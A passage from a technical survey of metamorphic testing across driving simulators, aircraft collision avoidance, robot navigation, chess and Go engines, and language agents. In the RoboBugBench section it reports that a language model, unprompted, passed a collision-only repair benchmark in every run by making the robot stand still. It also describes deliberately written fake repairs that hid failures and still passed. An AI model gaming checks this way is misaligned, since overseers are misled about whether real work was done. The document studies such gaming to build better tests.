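Now the tester removes the nearer car. The oncoming driver sees a gap and turns immediately, and one second later both cars reach the same spot. The tested car could not have stopped in time, because braking at 6.5 metres per second squared takes $15^2/13 \approx 17$ metres and it had 15. If there was also no room to swerve, the crash was unavoidable. A relaxation oracle would still report a bug, because the policy succeeded in the supposedly harder scene and failed in the easier one. The step $P^*(s) \ge P^*(t)$ in the proof fails here, because the lowest possible failure probability is 0 with the extra car and 1 without it.

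One remedy is to record how the other cars moved in the first run and replay those movements in the second. The oncoming driver then waits for a car that is no longer there, and the relation holds again. But the replayed cars also don't react when the tested car behaves differently, so if it brakes earlier than before, the car behind may hit it.

Another option is to use the relation only where it holds. DeVries and Fredericks do this in *Triggering Adaptation via Contextual Metamorphic Relations* by attaching a condition to each relation and checking the relation only when the condition is true. Their example is a toy drone with one relation for climbing and another for descending. In traffic, the condition could be that the other cars moved in the same way in both runs. This would exclude the junction, but in dense traffic it might also exclude almost every other case.

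The tester can check more directly by repeating the tested car's successful actions in the quieter scene. If they avoid the crash there, the car had a safe choice and the bug is real. At the junction, they would lead to the same crash, so the tester would know not to trust the report.

A test based on a false relation can still be useful. Researchers at the Fraunhofer Center for Experimental Software Engineering rotated everything around a simulated drone except the sun. The rotation was not supposed to affect how the drone flew, but in some orientations a shadow fell on the landing pad and the drone had trouble landing. The shadow meant the scenes weren't equivalent, but the test revealed a weakness in the drone's vision.

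### Two systems in the same encounter

Aircraft collision avoidance allows another kind of comparison, because regulators already had a working system, TCAS, when they developed its successor, ACAS X. Both systems track nearby aircraft and tell pilots to climb, descend or hold their vertical speed. In *Adaptive Stress Testing*, Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues (2018) searched for encounters in which one system fails and the other doesn't.

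They ran two copies of a simulator side by side, one with each system, and used a learning algorithm to choose the random events. A failure was a near mid-air collision, in which two aircraft come within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically. The algorithm's total reward for a pair of runs was

$$R_E(e_1-e_2) \;-\; (1-e_1)\,d_1 \;+\; (1-e_2)\,d_2 \;+\; \log p_1 + \log p_2.$$

Here $e_1$ is 1 if the tested system fails and 0 otherwise, $d_1$ is the smallest distance between its aircraft, and $p_1$ is the likelihood of the random events in its run. $e_2$, $d_2$ and $p_2$ are the same quantities for the other system, and $R_E$ is a fixed bonus. The search therefore looks for the most likely events that bring the aircraft together under one system and keep them apart under the other.

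Lee and colleagues searched from 2,700 starting situations drawn from a statistical model of American radar data. They allowed 3,000 iterations per situation and kept the ten best pairs of runs.

| System that fails | Near-collisions in 27,000 pairs | Starting situations involved |
|---|---|---|
| ACAS X, but not TCAS | 28 | 10 |
| TCAS, but not ACAS X | 39 | 22 |

The last column is the better comparison, because several of the near-collisions can come from small variations of one encounter.

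In one of the ten, each aircraft was moving vertically toward the other at more than 70 feet per second. ACAS X instructed both pilots to level off, but the aircraft passed through each other's altitude before the pilots could respond. ACAS X then strengthened its original instructions, which now brought the aircraft back together. In the same encounter, TCAS gave no instruction, and the aircraft passed safely.

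The safe run is almost a witness. Both simulators use the same random seed, but it can produce different pilot movements once the two systems give different instructions, so TCAS may have had an easier encounter from then on. The search rewards any difference between the two outcomes, so it will also favour differences caused by this kind of luck. Replaying the same pilot movements in both simulators, as far as the instructions allowed, would help to rule out such luck.

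Even with the genuine failures, ACAS X was safer than TCAS in large sets of simulated encounters, reducing the probability of a near-collision by 17% to 54%. Some of its failures come from alerting later, which also spares pilots many unnecessary alerts. A developer may reasonably leave such a bug unfixed if fixing it would cause more trouble in common situations.

### Robots that take the long way round

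A robot can also complete its task but waste time doing it. *Detecting Non-Optimal Decisions of Embodied Agents via Diversity-Guided Metamorphic Testing* tests for such waste in four SPOC models, neural networks that navigate by camera. The models searched for objects such as a pillow or a toilet in AI2-THOR, a simulator of household rooms.

Besides the two relations described earlier, the study uses two that interfere with the route. One sends the agent towards a different object for the first quarter of the trip, and the other replaces a single action halfway through. Neither should make the whole trip shorter. Each relation has 200 original and 200 altered test cases.

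| Change | Altered trip was shorter |
|---|---|
| Detour towards another object | 33.6% |
| One action replaced | 20.3% |
| Narrower field of view | 36.9% |
| Different materials or lighting | 37.0% |

The average was 31.9%, compared with 27.3% for the best existing method. In one case the agent took 367 steps to reach a toilet, but only 113 when it had to make an extra stop on the way.

The researchers inspected the violations and sorted them into four patterns, including poor exploration and trouble recognising objects. Confirming that a shorter route existed takes little further checking, because the shorter trip goes through the same rooms and the agent could in principle have made the same moves in the original task.

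The agent doesn't know where the toilet is, so even a sensible search may start in the wrong room and miss the shorter trip. If the original and altered searches were equally good and differed only by luck, the altered trip would be shorter about half the time. The 31.9% rate therefore doesn't measure how often the agent chose badly given what it had seen. Comparing average trip lengths would be more informative, because luck in single cases can't explain a detour that shortens the average trip.

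The shorter trips don't seem to be due to luck alone. Random changes to the network's weights shortened trips in only 2% to 3% of cases, although a damaged network may fail to find the object. Detection errors don't fully explain the shorter trips either, because one of the four models receives correct object detections from the simulator and its trips still became shorter in 50.3% of the detour tests.

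### How far can testers trust the simulator?

Nearly all of these results come from simulation, and errors in a simulator can create failures. In the aircraft study, the sensors are perfect and pilots always obey instructions after a fixed delay, five seconds for the first. The simulator also leaves out the early warnings that make real pilots more cautious. Some of the near-collisions depend on a pilot suddenly climbing or diving towards the other aircraft, which Lee and colleagues consider even rarer in reality than in their model.

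Flight tests can't settle such cases directly. As *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (2025) explains, developers fly only a few scripted encounters, and the aircraft must stay safely apart throughout. These flights are still useful for checking the simulator. If simulated aircraft climb faster than real ones, for example, the difference should show up even in a safe encounter.

A more ordinary problem is that the same test can give different results. In two of Autoware's U-turn scenarios, the same car in the same situation crashed in some runs but not others. Three runs are too few to catch such failures reliably, because a system that crashes 30% of the time has a $0.7^3$, or about 34%, chance of finishing all three without a crash.

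Chance can also make good software fail a test. *RoboBugBench* (Tuzikov, 2026) tests repairs to a robot's navigation software by driving the repaired robot in a simulator, and a repair must pass all three of its runs. If a correct repair has a 90% chance of passing each run, the test rejects it about 27% of the time.

### A robot that never moves never crashes

RoboBugBench tests language models on repairing 33 real defects. In an early version, ten of the fifteen tasks checked only that the robot didn't collide with anything. Tuzikov suspected that a fake repair could pass by stopping the robot, and tried it. The robot moved only about $10^{-18}$ metres, but the benchmark recorded a successful repair. A language model then found the same trick in all five runs without being told about it.

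Under that criterion, the motionless robot has no bug, because it scores 1 for avoiding collisions and no policy can score higher. The fault is in the testing objective, which omits the task the robot is meant to do.

Tuzikov therefore added criteria that the robot already met before the repair, along with a second mission that the repair must not disrupt. In the final version, none of the three tested models passed by breaking something that had worked before.

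Tuzikov wrote fake repairs for 11 of the defects, each of which hid the failure without fixing its cause, and all 11 still passed the broader objective. In one case, the navigation software divides by a number that the operator can change, so setting that number to zero crashes the software. The fake repair accepts the new number, reports success and then ignores it.

Part of the trouble was that the benchmark checked whether each run fell within a range of acceptable values. A statistical comparison of all the runs with those of a correctly repaired robot caught 4 of the 11 fakes and accepted all 5 correct repairs. A looser threshold caught 7 fakes but rejected 1 correct repair. These are small numbers, and another set of fakes might give different results.

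The remaining fake repairs are harder to catch because the robot moves in almost the same way as it does after a correct repair. No rule can tell two repairs apart if their recorded measurements are identical. To catch the fake that ignores the operator's number, the test would have to record which number the software used.

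## What can be tested when the policy plays better than people?

Testers can judge driving software by asking whether a careful human driver would have avoided the crash, but they have no such standard for chess engines, because the best ones beat every human player. Méndez, Benito Parejo and Núñez García (2023) ask how a tester could call an evaluation or a move wrong if the engine plays better than the tester. Because chess has exact rules, however, testers can use relations between positions that are certain to hold, which is rarely possible in traffic.

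A chess engine searches through possible continuations and returns a recommended move and an *evaluation*, a number that estimates which player is winning and by how much. The tests compare the evaluations of related positions.

### Relations on a chessboard

Suppose White has a king on g1 and a rook on a1, Black has only a king on e8, and it is White's turn. Reflecting the board from left to right puts the white king on b1, the rook on h1 and the black king on d8. Every move in the original position has a counterpart in the reflected one. For example, moving the rook from a1 to a7 becomes moving it from h1 to h7. White's prospects are therefore the same in both positions, so both must receive the same evaluation.

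People know that White can win this position, but the argument also works for positions that nobody understands. Reflection is valid only if neither player can still castle, because the king doesn't start in the middle of its row. Rotating the board 180 degrees also requires that there are no pawns, since pawns move in only one direction. Swapping the two sides' pieces and letting the other player move works for any position. If positive numbers favour White, the swap should reverse the sign of the evaluation.

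Another relation compares the engine's evaluations before and after its recommended move is played. The evaluation before the move already assumes that both players will play well, so playing the move shouldn't change it much. A small change is normal because there is less uncertainty once the game has advanced. If a player has only one legal move, playing it shouldn't affect the evaluation either.

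### What an inconsistency proves

Let $a$ and $b$ be an engine's evaluations of two equivalent positions, and let $v$ be the correct value, which nobody knows. Then

$$|a-v| + |b-v| \;\ge\; |a-b|.$$

If the engine gives 0.5 for a position and −0.1 for its reflection, the two errors add up to at least 0.6. At least one evaluation is therefore wrong by 0.3 or more, but the tester can't tell which, and both may be wrong.

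A relaxation oracle identifies which of the two states is the bug because it compares actual results, whereas an evaluation is only an estimate. Méndez and colleagues use one relation that resembles a relaxation, replacing a piece with a stronger one, such as a rook with a queen. This should never worsen the evaluation for the player who gets the stronger piece. If it does, the tester still doesn't know whether the old evaluation was too high or the new one too low.

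Agreement between two evaluations is even weaker evidence that they are correct. A program that rated every chess position as 0 would pass all the symmetry tests, even though its ratings ignore the position.

### How consistent is a superhuman engine?

Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023), in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, tested Leela Chess Zero, an open-source engine that combines a neural network with a search. Its evaluations run from −1 for a certain loss to 1 for a certain win. The researchers let it search 400 positions per evaluation, which is enough for superhuman play. Most of the test positions came from the middle of master-level games. For one test, the researchers generated positions without pawns, rotated or reflected each board in seven ways, and recorded the largest difference in evaluation.

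| Check | Positions | Difference above 0.05 | Above 0.25 | Above 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Board turned or reflected | 200,000 | 20.2% | 0.6% | 0.09% |
| Recommended move played | 400,000 | 19.5% | 0.2% | 0.03% |
| Only legal move played | 400,000 | 6.3% | 0.05% | 0.01% |
| Sides swapped | 400,000 | 0.4% | 0.01% | under 0.01% |

Large inconsistencies are rare, but 0.03% of 400,000 positions is about 120. The top row isn't directly comparable with the others, because each board had seven chances to produce a large difference and the positions were artificial.

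More search helped, though slowly. When Leela searched eight times as many positions, the share of recommended moves that changed the evaluation by more than 0.25 fell from 0.2% to 0.03%.

Fluri and colleagues also tried a guided search for inconsistencies. It started with 1,000 random boards, kept those with the largest differences, and made new boards from them by moving pieces or swapping pieces between boards. The table compares this search with random sampling, using 50,000 boards for each method and 1,600 searched positions per evaluation.

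| Difference in evaluation | Random sampling | Guided search, three runs |
|---|---|---|
| Above 0.05 | 15.0% | 8.5–8.9% |
| Above 0.1 | 3.8% | 3.7–3.8% |
| Above 0.25 | 0.4% | 0.9–1.2% |
| Above 0.5 | 0.05% | 0.2–0.5% |
| Above 0.75 | 0.01% | 0.08–0.2% |

Guidance helped only in finding the large differences, which a developer would most want to see. The comparison may be uneven, since the guided search considered only 180-degree turns, while random testing in the main experiment used all seven changes. The guided search also builds new boards from old ones, so many of its finds may show the same weakness, just as some fuzzers count many crashes caused by the same bug.

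Engines that play about equally well can differ in consistency. Fluri and colleagues tested two versions of Stockfish, another leading engine, and adjusted the amount of search until each played about as well as Leela. The version with a neural network needed about 81,000 positions per evaluation, and the version with hand-written evaluation rules needed about 4.1 million. Rotating or reflecting the board changed the evaluation by more than 0.25 in 3.6% of cases for the neural network version and 1.2% for the hand-written one. When the hand-written version searched only 81,000 positions, its rate rose to 12.4%, so its better result seems to come from the extra search.

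### A disputed result for Stockfish

Méndez and colleagues tested Stockfish 15 on more than 40,000 positions and found violations of every relation they tried. In *Re-evaluating Metamorphic Testing of Chess Engines*, Martin, Khelladi and colleagues (2025) repeated the tests and got nearly the same numbers under the original conditions.

The number of violations depends on how much difference the tester tolerates. Stockfish measures advantages in *centipawns*, or hundredths of a pawn. A player who is 1,000 or 1,100 centipawns ahead will almost certainly win, but going from 50 to 150 turns a slight advantage into a comfortable one. The tests therefore ignore a difference if it is small either in centipawns or relative to the evaluations. Swapping the sides produced violations in 30.9% of positions with the strictest limits and 10.5% with the loosest, which ignored differences of up to 100 centipawns.

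Martin and colleagues doubted that these violations mattered. The original tests had used a search depth of only 10 half-moves, where a half-move is one move by one player. Four titled players told the team that this depth was too low for any purpose. Many of the positions were also random arrangements, endgames or checkmate puzzles.

Deeper search lowered the violation rate for swapped sides only when the test also used positions from real games. On the original positions, increasing the depth from 10 to 15 or 20 raised the rate by an average of 6.9 percentage points. Using only positions from real games, at depth 10, left the average rate about the same, although large differences became rarer. On positions from real games, a depth of 20 lowered the rate by an average of 7.7 points. Among 21,000 positions from the online platform Lichess, left-right reflection produced violations in 3.4%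 of cases on average, and almost none when the test ignored differences of up to 30 centipawns.

Whether a test finds a violation can depend on the search depth. In one position from a game by the grandmaster Magnus Carlsen, Stockfish at depth 20 put White ahead by 66 centipawns, but with the sides swapped it put Black ahead by 217 instead of 66. The two evaluations agreed closely enough to pass the test at depths 19 and 21, and at every depth from 25 to 30. Martin and colleagues analyzed 200 realistic positions for up to 15 minutes each, and in every case the violations stopped beyond some depth. They could return with a longer search, but in principle an unlimited search would solve the position exactly and remove every inconsistency.

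### Is an inconsistent evaluation a bug?

Martin and colleagues traced many of the violations to the order in which Stockfish examines moves. The program uses the results from earlier moves to decide which later ones to skip. On a reflected board, the corresponding moves come up in a different order, so the program skips different continuations and may reach a different estimate.

To test this explanation, they changed the program so that corresponding moves came up in the same order. At depth 10, this eliminated 95.4% of the differences between random positions and their side-swapped versions, and 64.5% for Lichess positions. They conclude that the inconsistency is a feature of the search, not a bug, and that forcing a fixed order would slow the engine without improving its play.

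The evidence is weaker at depth 20, where the same change completely removed only 10.0% of the differences for random positions and 4.9% for Lichess positions. About half of the differences disappear if those below 0.4 pawns are ignored. Most of the largest differences arose because Stockfish found a checkmate in one position but missed it in the other. This may also explain why deeper search raised the violation rate on the original set, which included many random and one-sided positions.

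When two evaluations are inconsistent, at least one is wrong, even if the cause is known. But an evaluation can be wrong without causing a worse move, so an inconsistency is only a reason to investigate the position.

The investigation sometimes finds a bad move. In a position from a master-level game, Leela recommended a rook move and gave Black a 68% chance of winning. After the move, its estimate fell to 0% because the move let White force checkmate. The forced checkmate shows the earlier estimate was wrong. To confirm a bug, the tester also needs a move that would have avoided the loss.

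Move order can't explain every evaluator's inconsistencies. *Beyond Accuracy* (Hu, Cao and colleagues, 2025) tested six language models using similar relations. In 500 pairs, each made up of a pawnless position and its 180-degree rotation, each model's two evaluations came within 300 centipawns of each other at most 10.6% of the time.

### Meaningless stones in Go

In *Are AlphaZero-like Agents Robust to Adversarial Perturbations?*, Lan, Zhang and colleagues (2022) found a way to tell which answer is wrong in the board game Go. Go players take turns placing stones and try to control more of the board than their opponent. The researchers took positions from recorded games and added one or two stones where they made no difference, usually deep inside territory that one player already controlled. They then checked whether a strong program switched from a good move to a losing one.

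The judge was KataGo, the strongest of the four programs they tested, running 800 search simulations per position. An altered position counted as a success for the attack only if it met these conditions:

1. The added stones changed the judge's estimate of the winning chances by at most 10 percentage points.
2. The tested program's original move was good, and its new move lowered the winning chances by at least 50 points.
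3. The original move was still good after the stones were added, and the new move would have been bad before.

The original move is the witness here because it is a better choice in the same altered position. The judge can also be wrong, so the tool makes it evaluate the original move even if its own search would have missed it.

Running the judge takes most of the time, so the tool runs the tested program first and calls the judge only if the program's answer has changed enough for the attack to be possible. This check rules out more than 99% of the altered positions.

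The table shows how many of 19 games contained at least one position where the attack made KataGo choose a losing move. With one simulation, KataGo relies on its network alone.

| Simulations by the tested program | One added stone | Up to two added stones |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16 | 19 |
| 10 | 18 | 19 |
| 25 | 15 | 19 |
| 50 | 4 | 13 |

With 50 simulations, the attack ran KataGo about 90,000 times per game on average and needed only one losing move to succeed, so these numbers don't mean that KataGo blunders in most positions. More search made the attack harder.

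The judge uses the same kind of network as the program it judges, so Lan and colleagues also asked three amateur players to check 100 examples. In 90% of cases, the players quickly agreed that the added stones were meaningless, and they agreed about the rest after more thought. They recognised every losing move by a network without search, but only 70% of those by programs with search, whose mistakes were subtler. The only evidence that the other 30% were mistakes is the judge's evaluation.

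The mistakes seem to happen partly because the networks rely heavily on the most recent moves, which are the added stones. Lan and colleagues averaged the network's outputs for the same position with the moves in the original order and in a changed order. Attacks with one stone then succeeded in 58% of games instead of 84%.

This attack changes the board directly, so it doesn't show that an opponent could lead the program into such a position. *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024) describes newly trained opponents that beat KataGo in actual games, even though KataGo's training had included positions from a known attack. One of them won 91% of its games against the strongest KataGo network from the end of 2023, using a new strategy that made KataGo repeatedly give away two stones. This strategy worked less well when KataGo searched more. A human expert could repeat the attacks.

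### Testing the predictions behind a decision

A program that plans ahead makes many predictions before it chooses a move, and some of these are easier to check than the move itself. In *Beyond Value*, Lam, Tabatabai and colleagues (2022) checked such predictions for an agent that plays the strategy game Tug of War. Two players buy buildings that produce soldiers, which march along two lanes and attack the opponent's bases. The agent chooses its purchases by searching two steps ahead, using a learned model to predict the result of each choice. It won 80% to 90% of its games against other trained agents.

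The tester writes rules that correct predictions must satisfy, and the software searches the agent's predictions for violations. For instance, a base can never regain health. The researchers examined one game that the agent lost, in which it made 103,520 predictions about the next state. In 26,540 of them, the health of the enemy's top base rose by more than five points. Using another rule, they found 663 states in which the agent had a type of soldier but no building that could produce it.

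Each of these violations shows exactly which prediction is wrong, because the rule supplies part of the answer. Lam and colleagues also use symmetry rules, such as the rule that swapping the two lanes should swap the predicted results. A violation of a symmetry rule, like a difference between two evaluations, doesn't show which prediction is wrong.

To find out whether other people could write such rules, the researchers recruited seven graduate students who had taken a course on reinforcement learning but didn't know the game. After a 30-minute tutorial, the students wrote 126 rules in the rest of a two-hour session. Of these, 98 followed from the rules of the game, 12 described what usually happens, and 16 were wrong, so a violation of one of those 16 would be a false alarm.

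A wrong prediction doesn't prove that the agent made a wrong decision. If the model overestimates the health of a base by the same amount after every possible purchase, the agent may still choose the best one. The study counts wrong predictions but doesn't measure how many of them changed the agent's choice. A tester could find out by correcting a prediction and running the search again.

The method requires predictions that people can read, such as the number of soldiers in each part of a lane. It doesn't work for programs like MuZero, which plan with internal states that no one knows how to translate into game positions.

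## Do metamorphic tests work on language agents?

Chess engines can be tested exactly because chess has exact rules. Requests in ordinary language seldom come with such rules, which makes metamorphic testing harder for a *language agent*, a language model that acts over many steps through tools, code or a computer interface. To book a flight, for example, an agent might search a database, compare offers, hold a seat and confirm the purchase.

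The agent's state consists of the text the model has received so far, including the user's request and tool results, and the contents of the systems behind its tools, such as the seats still free on each flight. A tester has to restore both before repeating a test. Even then the agent may act differently, because the model normally picks each word at random according to its output probabilities. A tester can often make it pick the most probable word every time, but according to *Bidirectional Empowerment of Metamorphic Testing and Large Language Models*, software and hardware details can still make the runs differ. Testers therefore usually have no equivalent of the fixed seed that makes a LunarLander run repeatable.

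### A budget of 500 and a budget of 600

Suppose a user asks an agent to book a flight from Vienna to Lisbon for at most 500 euros, and the agent books one for 480. The tester then raises the limit to 600. Every flight that met the first limit also meets the second, so the agent should succeed again. But the second task is a true relaxation of the first only if the rest of the test stays the same:

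| What must stay fixed | What could go wrong otherwise |
|---|---|
| Prices and free seats | The 480-euro flight sells out between the two runs |
| The tools | The booking system asks for a manager's approval when the budget is above 500 |
| The wording, apart from the number | "At most 500" becomes "about 600", so a 480-euro flight no longer fits |
| The rule for success | The user wants the fastest flight within the budget, and a faster one costs 550 |

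The relation still holds even if the search tool takes a maximum price from the agent, because an agent with 600 to spend can still search for flights up to 500. If the user wants the cheapest flight, the relation becomes stronger, since both versions should lead to a flight at the same price.

With all this held constant, the tool calls recorded in the first run would also complete the second task. If the agent succeeds with 500 but fails with 600, the failure was avoidable, by the same argument as for the emptier road in Highway. A failure with 500 and a success with 600 would not show that the failure was avoidable, because the cheapest flight might cost 550.

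When an agent behaves randomly, rerunning the same task is an even simpler way to show that a failure was avoidable. If the agent succeeds in six of ten runs with a budget of 600, those six runs prove that the other four failures were avoidable. The version with a budget of 500 is only needed when the agent fails every run with 600, or when the tester wants to know whether the larger budget itself makes the agent worse. Answering the second question takes many runs.

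### Keeping the meaning or easing the task

Most published relations for language models are meant to preserve a task's meaning, for instance by rewording the request, renaming a tool or listing the user's conditions in another order. The agent should do equally well on both versions, so doing worse on either one suggests a problem. A larger budget instead makes the task easier, so the agent is only expected to do no worse.

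Metamorphic tests that reword a request without changing its meaning can be applied to almost any request, but someone has to judge whether the meaning stayed the same. People could disagree about whether "book a cheap flight" and "book a budget flight" are equivalent. Tests that rely on comparing numbers, such as 480 and 600, don't need this judgement.

How the tester judges the result also affects what a violation proves. If a model answers a question differently after it is reworded, at least one answer is wrong, but the tester doesn't know which, just as with two different evaluations of a chess position. But when an agent makes a booking, it leaves a record, so a program can check whether the right passenger has a seat at an allowed price and identify the run that failed.

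### How many reported errors are real?

The largest study of such relations is *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing*. The researchers collected 191 relations from a search of 1,024 papers and turned 36 of them into automatic tests. They ran these tests on GPT-4, Llama 3.1 70B and Hermes 2 for four tasks: answering questions about a passage, deciding whether one sentence follows from another, rating how positive a text is, and identifying how two people or things are related.

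In 561,267 tests, the models violated the metamorphic relations 18% of the time on average. GPT-4 had the lowest rate, at 14%. The rate varied much more between relations than between models, from almost zero to 80%. It was highest for tests that swap two entities whose relationship has a direction, such as a parent and a child, which should reverse the relationship in the model's answer.

In the manual check mentioned earlier, about 62% of the sampled violations were real errors. The sample size is 937 in the study's introduction but 967 in its results section. Terragni (2026), one of the researchers, also gives 937 in the column *From Untestable to Testable*. The sample contained up to three violations for each combination of model, task and relation, which gives rare violations as much weight as common ones, so the share of real errors among all the violations could be higher or lower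 than 62%.

Faulty changes to the input were the most common cause of false alarms. Under one relation, a misspelling should not change the answer, but the tool turned "capital" into "apitpul" in a question about Chile, which is too garbled to expect anyone to recognize. In other cases, the relation required a different answer, but the change to the input was too small to produce one.

Comparing answers also caused false alarms. The tool used a smaller language model to score how similar two answers were. In question answering, 31% of the false alarms arose because the tool treated "unknown" and a similar reply as different, though they meant the same. In naming relations, 24% arose because more than one answer was right; for example, Charles II was both the son and the successor of Charles I.

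*LLMORPH* (Cho, Ruberto and Terragni, 2025), the paper describing the tool, reports false-alarm rates from 0% to 70%, depending on the relation and the task. A tester can therefore get a much lower false-alarm rate than the average by choosing relations carefully.

They also show that it can be hard to decide what counts as an error. In one example, a passage says that the area in which a glacier forms is called a cirque, and the question asks which features glaciers form. GPT-4o first answered "unknown", then "cirque" after the tool added some spaces. Cho and colleagues count the second answer as wrong because the passage doesn't say that glaciers form cirques. Glaciers do form cirques, so the verdict depends on the prompt's instruction to use only the passage.

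Rerunning a test doesn't reliably separate real errors from false alarms. In the larger study, the researchers reran all 99,099 failing tests until each had run ten times, and 28% failed every time. Among the cases checked by hand, 21% of the real errors failed all ten times, compared with 46% of the false alarms caused by a faulty change to the input, since rerunning a test doesn't fix its input.

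The tests also missed most wrong answers. The researchers used data with known answers, so they could count the errors that a tester without them would miss. In about 27% of tests, the original answer was wrong but the relation held, and in about 10%, it was wrong and the relation failed. The relations therefore flagged only about a quarter of the cases with a wrong original answer.

### Relations taken from logic

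One way to avoid faulty rewording is to change the logic first and write the sentence afterwards. *LGMT* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2026) does this with 20 types of relation from first-order logic, the standard formal language for statements about "all" and "some". A test gives the model some premises and asks whether a conclusion is true, false or unknown. Changing "All birds can fly" to "anything that cannot fly is not a bird" should not change the answer, because the two statements are logically equivalent.

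They tested six models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude 4.5 Sonnet, on 3,091 pairs of questions. The models gave inconsistent answers in 20.8% to 29.4% of pairs. The type of change mattered more than the model:

| Change | Average share of inconsistent answers |
|---|---|
| Reordering, repeating or regrouping premises, or adding an irrelevant one | 16.3% |
| Rewriting a formula in an equivalent form | 24.8% |
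| Replacing names or properties with new symbols | 33.1% |
| Adding something empty to the conclusion, such as "or five times five equals one" | 33.8% |

In one renaming test, a model correctly accepted a conclusion about a program that summarises text. When abstract symbols replaced the meaningful words, it answered "unknown", although the logic was the same. The model had apparently relied on the meaning of the words.

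Only 5 of the 360 reported violations, about 1.4%, were found to be false alarms. The true rate is probably higher, because people checked only the 54 cases that GPT-5.4 had flagged as suspicious, and any faulty translation among the other 306 would have gone unnoticed. Even so, the rate would have to be many times higher to approach the earlier study's 38%. The method works only on questions that someone can write as formulas. It also misses answers that are wrong in the same way twice, which made up between 9.8% and 29.4% of pairs, depending on the model and the reasoning instructions in the prompt.

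Some of the inconsistencies could be due to chance. Zhou and colleagues tried to prevent this by having the models always pick the most probable word, but the two reasoning models didn't allow that setting. *Revealing what benchmark scores hide* (2026) measures how much chance contributes in four smaller or older models. When these models always picked the most probable word, repeated answers to the same wording differed in correctness in 0.2% to 4.9% of cases. With random word choice, different wordings disagreed more than repeated answers in 11 of 12 comparisons. For Qwen-3 8B on a test of common misconceptions, different wordings disagreed in 17.2% of cases and repeated answers in 6.6%. Wording therefore has an effect of its own, but a tester who doesn't measure how often repeated answers disagree would attribute the whole 17.2% to wording.

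### Are newer models still sensitive to wording?

Several recent models hardly react to wording when making simple numerical choices. Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors*, asked models to choose between a sure number of tokens and a 50% chance of 20 tokens. They varied the sure amount from 5 to 15 to estimate how many tokens the gamble was worth to each model. They also changed the prompt in 68 ways that shouldn't matter, such as replacing "50% chance" with "5 in 10 times" or adding that a financial adviser would review the choice.

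Leaving out the fifth of the changes with the most unusual results, the estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Grok 4.6 moved by at most 0.004 tokens. Those for Claude Opus 5 moved by about 0.9. (The study's text calls Claude Opus 5 the most stable of the four, but its measure counts variation, so the higher numbers mean the opposite.)

Mikaelson and colleagues think newer models are more stable because they tend to calculate the expected payoff of each option and choose the larger one. This stops wording from affecting their choices, but it can also stop relevant facts from doing so. Some of the newest models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, responded surprisingly little to details such as legal constraints. A test that only checks whether the choice stays the same would pass them. Testers also need relations that require the choice to change, for example when the cheaper flight needs a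 visa that the passenger doesn't have.

Models still answer less uniform questions inconsistently. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The five best models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try, but averaged 86% when they had to be right consistently across repeated tries and close variants of a question.

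Part of this drop is arithmetic. If a model is right 97% of the time and its errors are independent, it gets four answers in a row right only $0.97^4$, or about 89%, of the time. The lower score is still the one that matters to a user who needs every answer to be right, but it doesn't show that the variants confused the models. Faisal (2026), in *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*, also reports that some variants change the objects or the layout, not just the wording, so one variant may be harder than another.

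Kelly and colleagues built the questions from ones that at least one of five models had already got wrong, so the questions aren't typical. Visual perception accounted for 73% of the remaining errors, which may matter little for an agent that reads only text but much more for one that works from screenshots.

### Tests of agents that use tools

Most of the evidence concerns single answers. We can infer little from it about agents, which can notice a mistake and correct it, or make a small mistake early and build on it. Fewer tests involve agents that use tools, and these mostly reword the task instead of making it easier.

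*ReliabilityBench* (Gupta, 2026) comes closest to the booking example. It contains 20 tasks in scheduling, travel, customer support and online shopping. The tester changes the request, lets the agent act, and checks the final state of the simulated system. In a travel task, the right passenger must end up with a confirmed reservation, but the agent may use different tool calls to make it. Checking the final state avoids the false alarms that come from comparing texts.

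The changes to the requests range from synonyms and new date formats to irrelevant details and mid-task corrections. Gemini 2.0 Flash succeeded in 155 of 160 runs (96.9%) with the original requests and 141 of 160 (88.1%) with the more heavily altered ones.

The drop would be unlikely to arise by chance if all the runs were independent. But each of the 20 tasks accounts for eight runs at each level of change, so two badly altered requests could explain all 14 additional failures. A correction in the middle of a task also changes more than the wording, since the agent may already have booked the wrong day and have to cancel that booking. The models are old as well. The other one, GPT-4o, scored almost the same on the altered requests, at 88.8%.

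Gupta also made tools fail at random, which lowered success by 7.5% for a simple agent design and 10% for one that reflects on its failures. A lower success rate does not prove there is a bug here, because broken tools make a task harder and a suspended account may make it impossible. Removing a tool failure, however, is a relaxation, so an agent that books a flight despite a timeout but fails the same task when every tool works has made an avoidable error.

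Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, tested 15 models on the benchmarks tau-bench, in which agents handle customer requests, and GAIA, which asks questions that require research and tools. They ran every task five times, tried five rewordings of it, and altered the tools, for instance by renaming parameters or returning data fields in a different order. They found that recent gains in ability had brought only small improvements in reliability.

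One measure of robustness to wording divides the success rate on reworded tasks by the rate on the originals and caps the result at 1. This can hide violations. If an agent solves 60 of 100 original tasks and 60 of the reworded ones, it scores 1, even if rewording made it fail 20 tasks it had solved and solve 20 it had failed. To find bugs, the tester has to compare the results task by task.

Another of their measures scores how consistently an agent succeeds or fails on a task. With success rate $\hat p$, the score is $(2\hat p-1)^2$. An agent that succeeds in all five runs scores 1, as does one that fails in all five, while one that succeeds in three scores 0.04. Like a metamorphic relation between two versions, the score can't detect an error that the agent makes every time.

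*Semantic invariance*, the requirement that rewording should not change the result, can also apply to the steps before the result. *Semantic Invariance in Agentic AI* (2026) compares the agent's written reasoning as well as its solution. This could show where two runs diverge, although two different lines of reasoning may both be sound. Terragni still lists metamorphic relations for agents as a task for future research.

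### How many runs does a comparison need?

Suppose the booking agent succeeds in eight of ten runs with a budget of 500 and in six of ten with 600. This apparent violation could be chance, because an agent that succeeds 70% of the time with either budget would show a difference of at least two successes in 46% of such tests.

To decide how many runs to make, the tester first chooses how often to accept an error. At the usual 5% level, a test reports a difference in 5% of cases where there is none. With 80% power, it detects a real difference of the expected size four times out of five. If the true success rates are $p_1$ and $p_2$, the number of runs needed for each version is approximately

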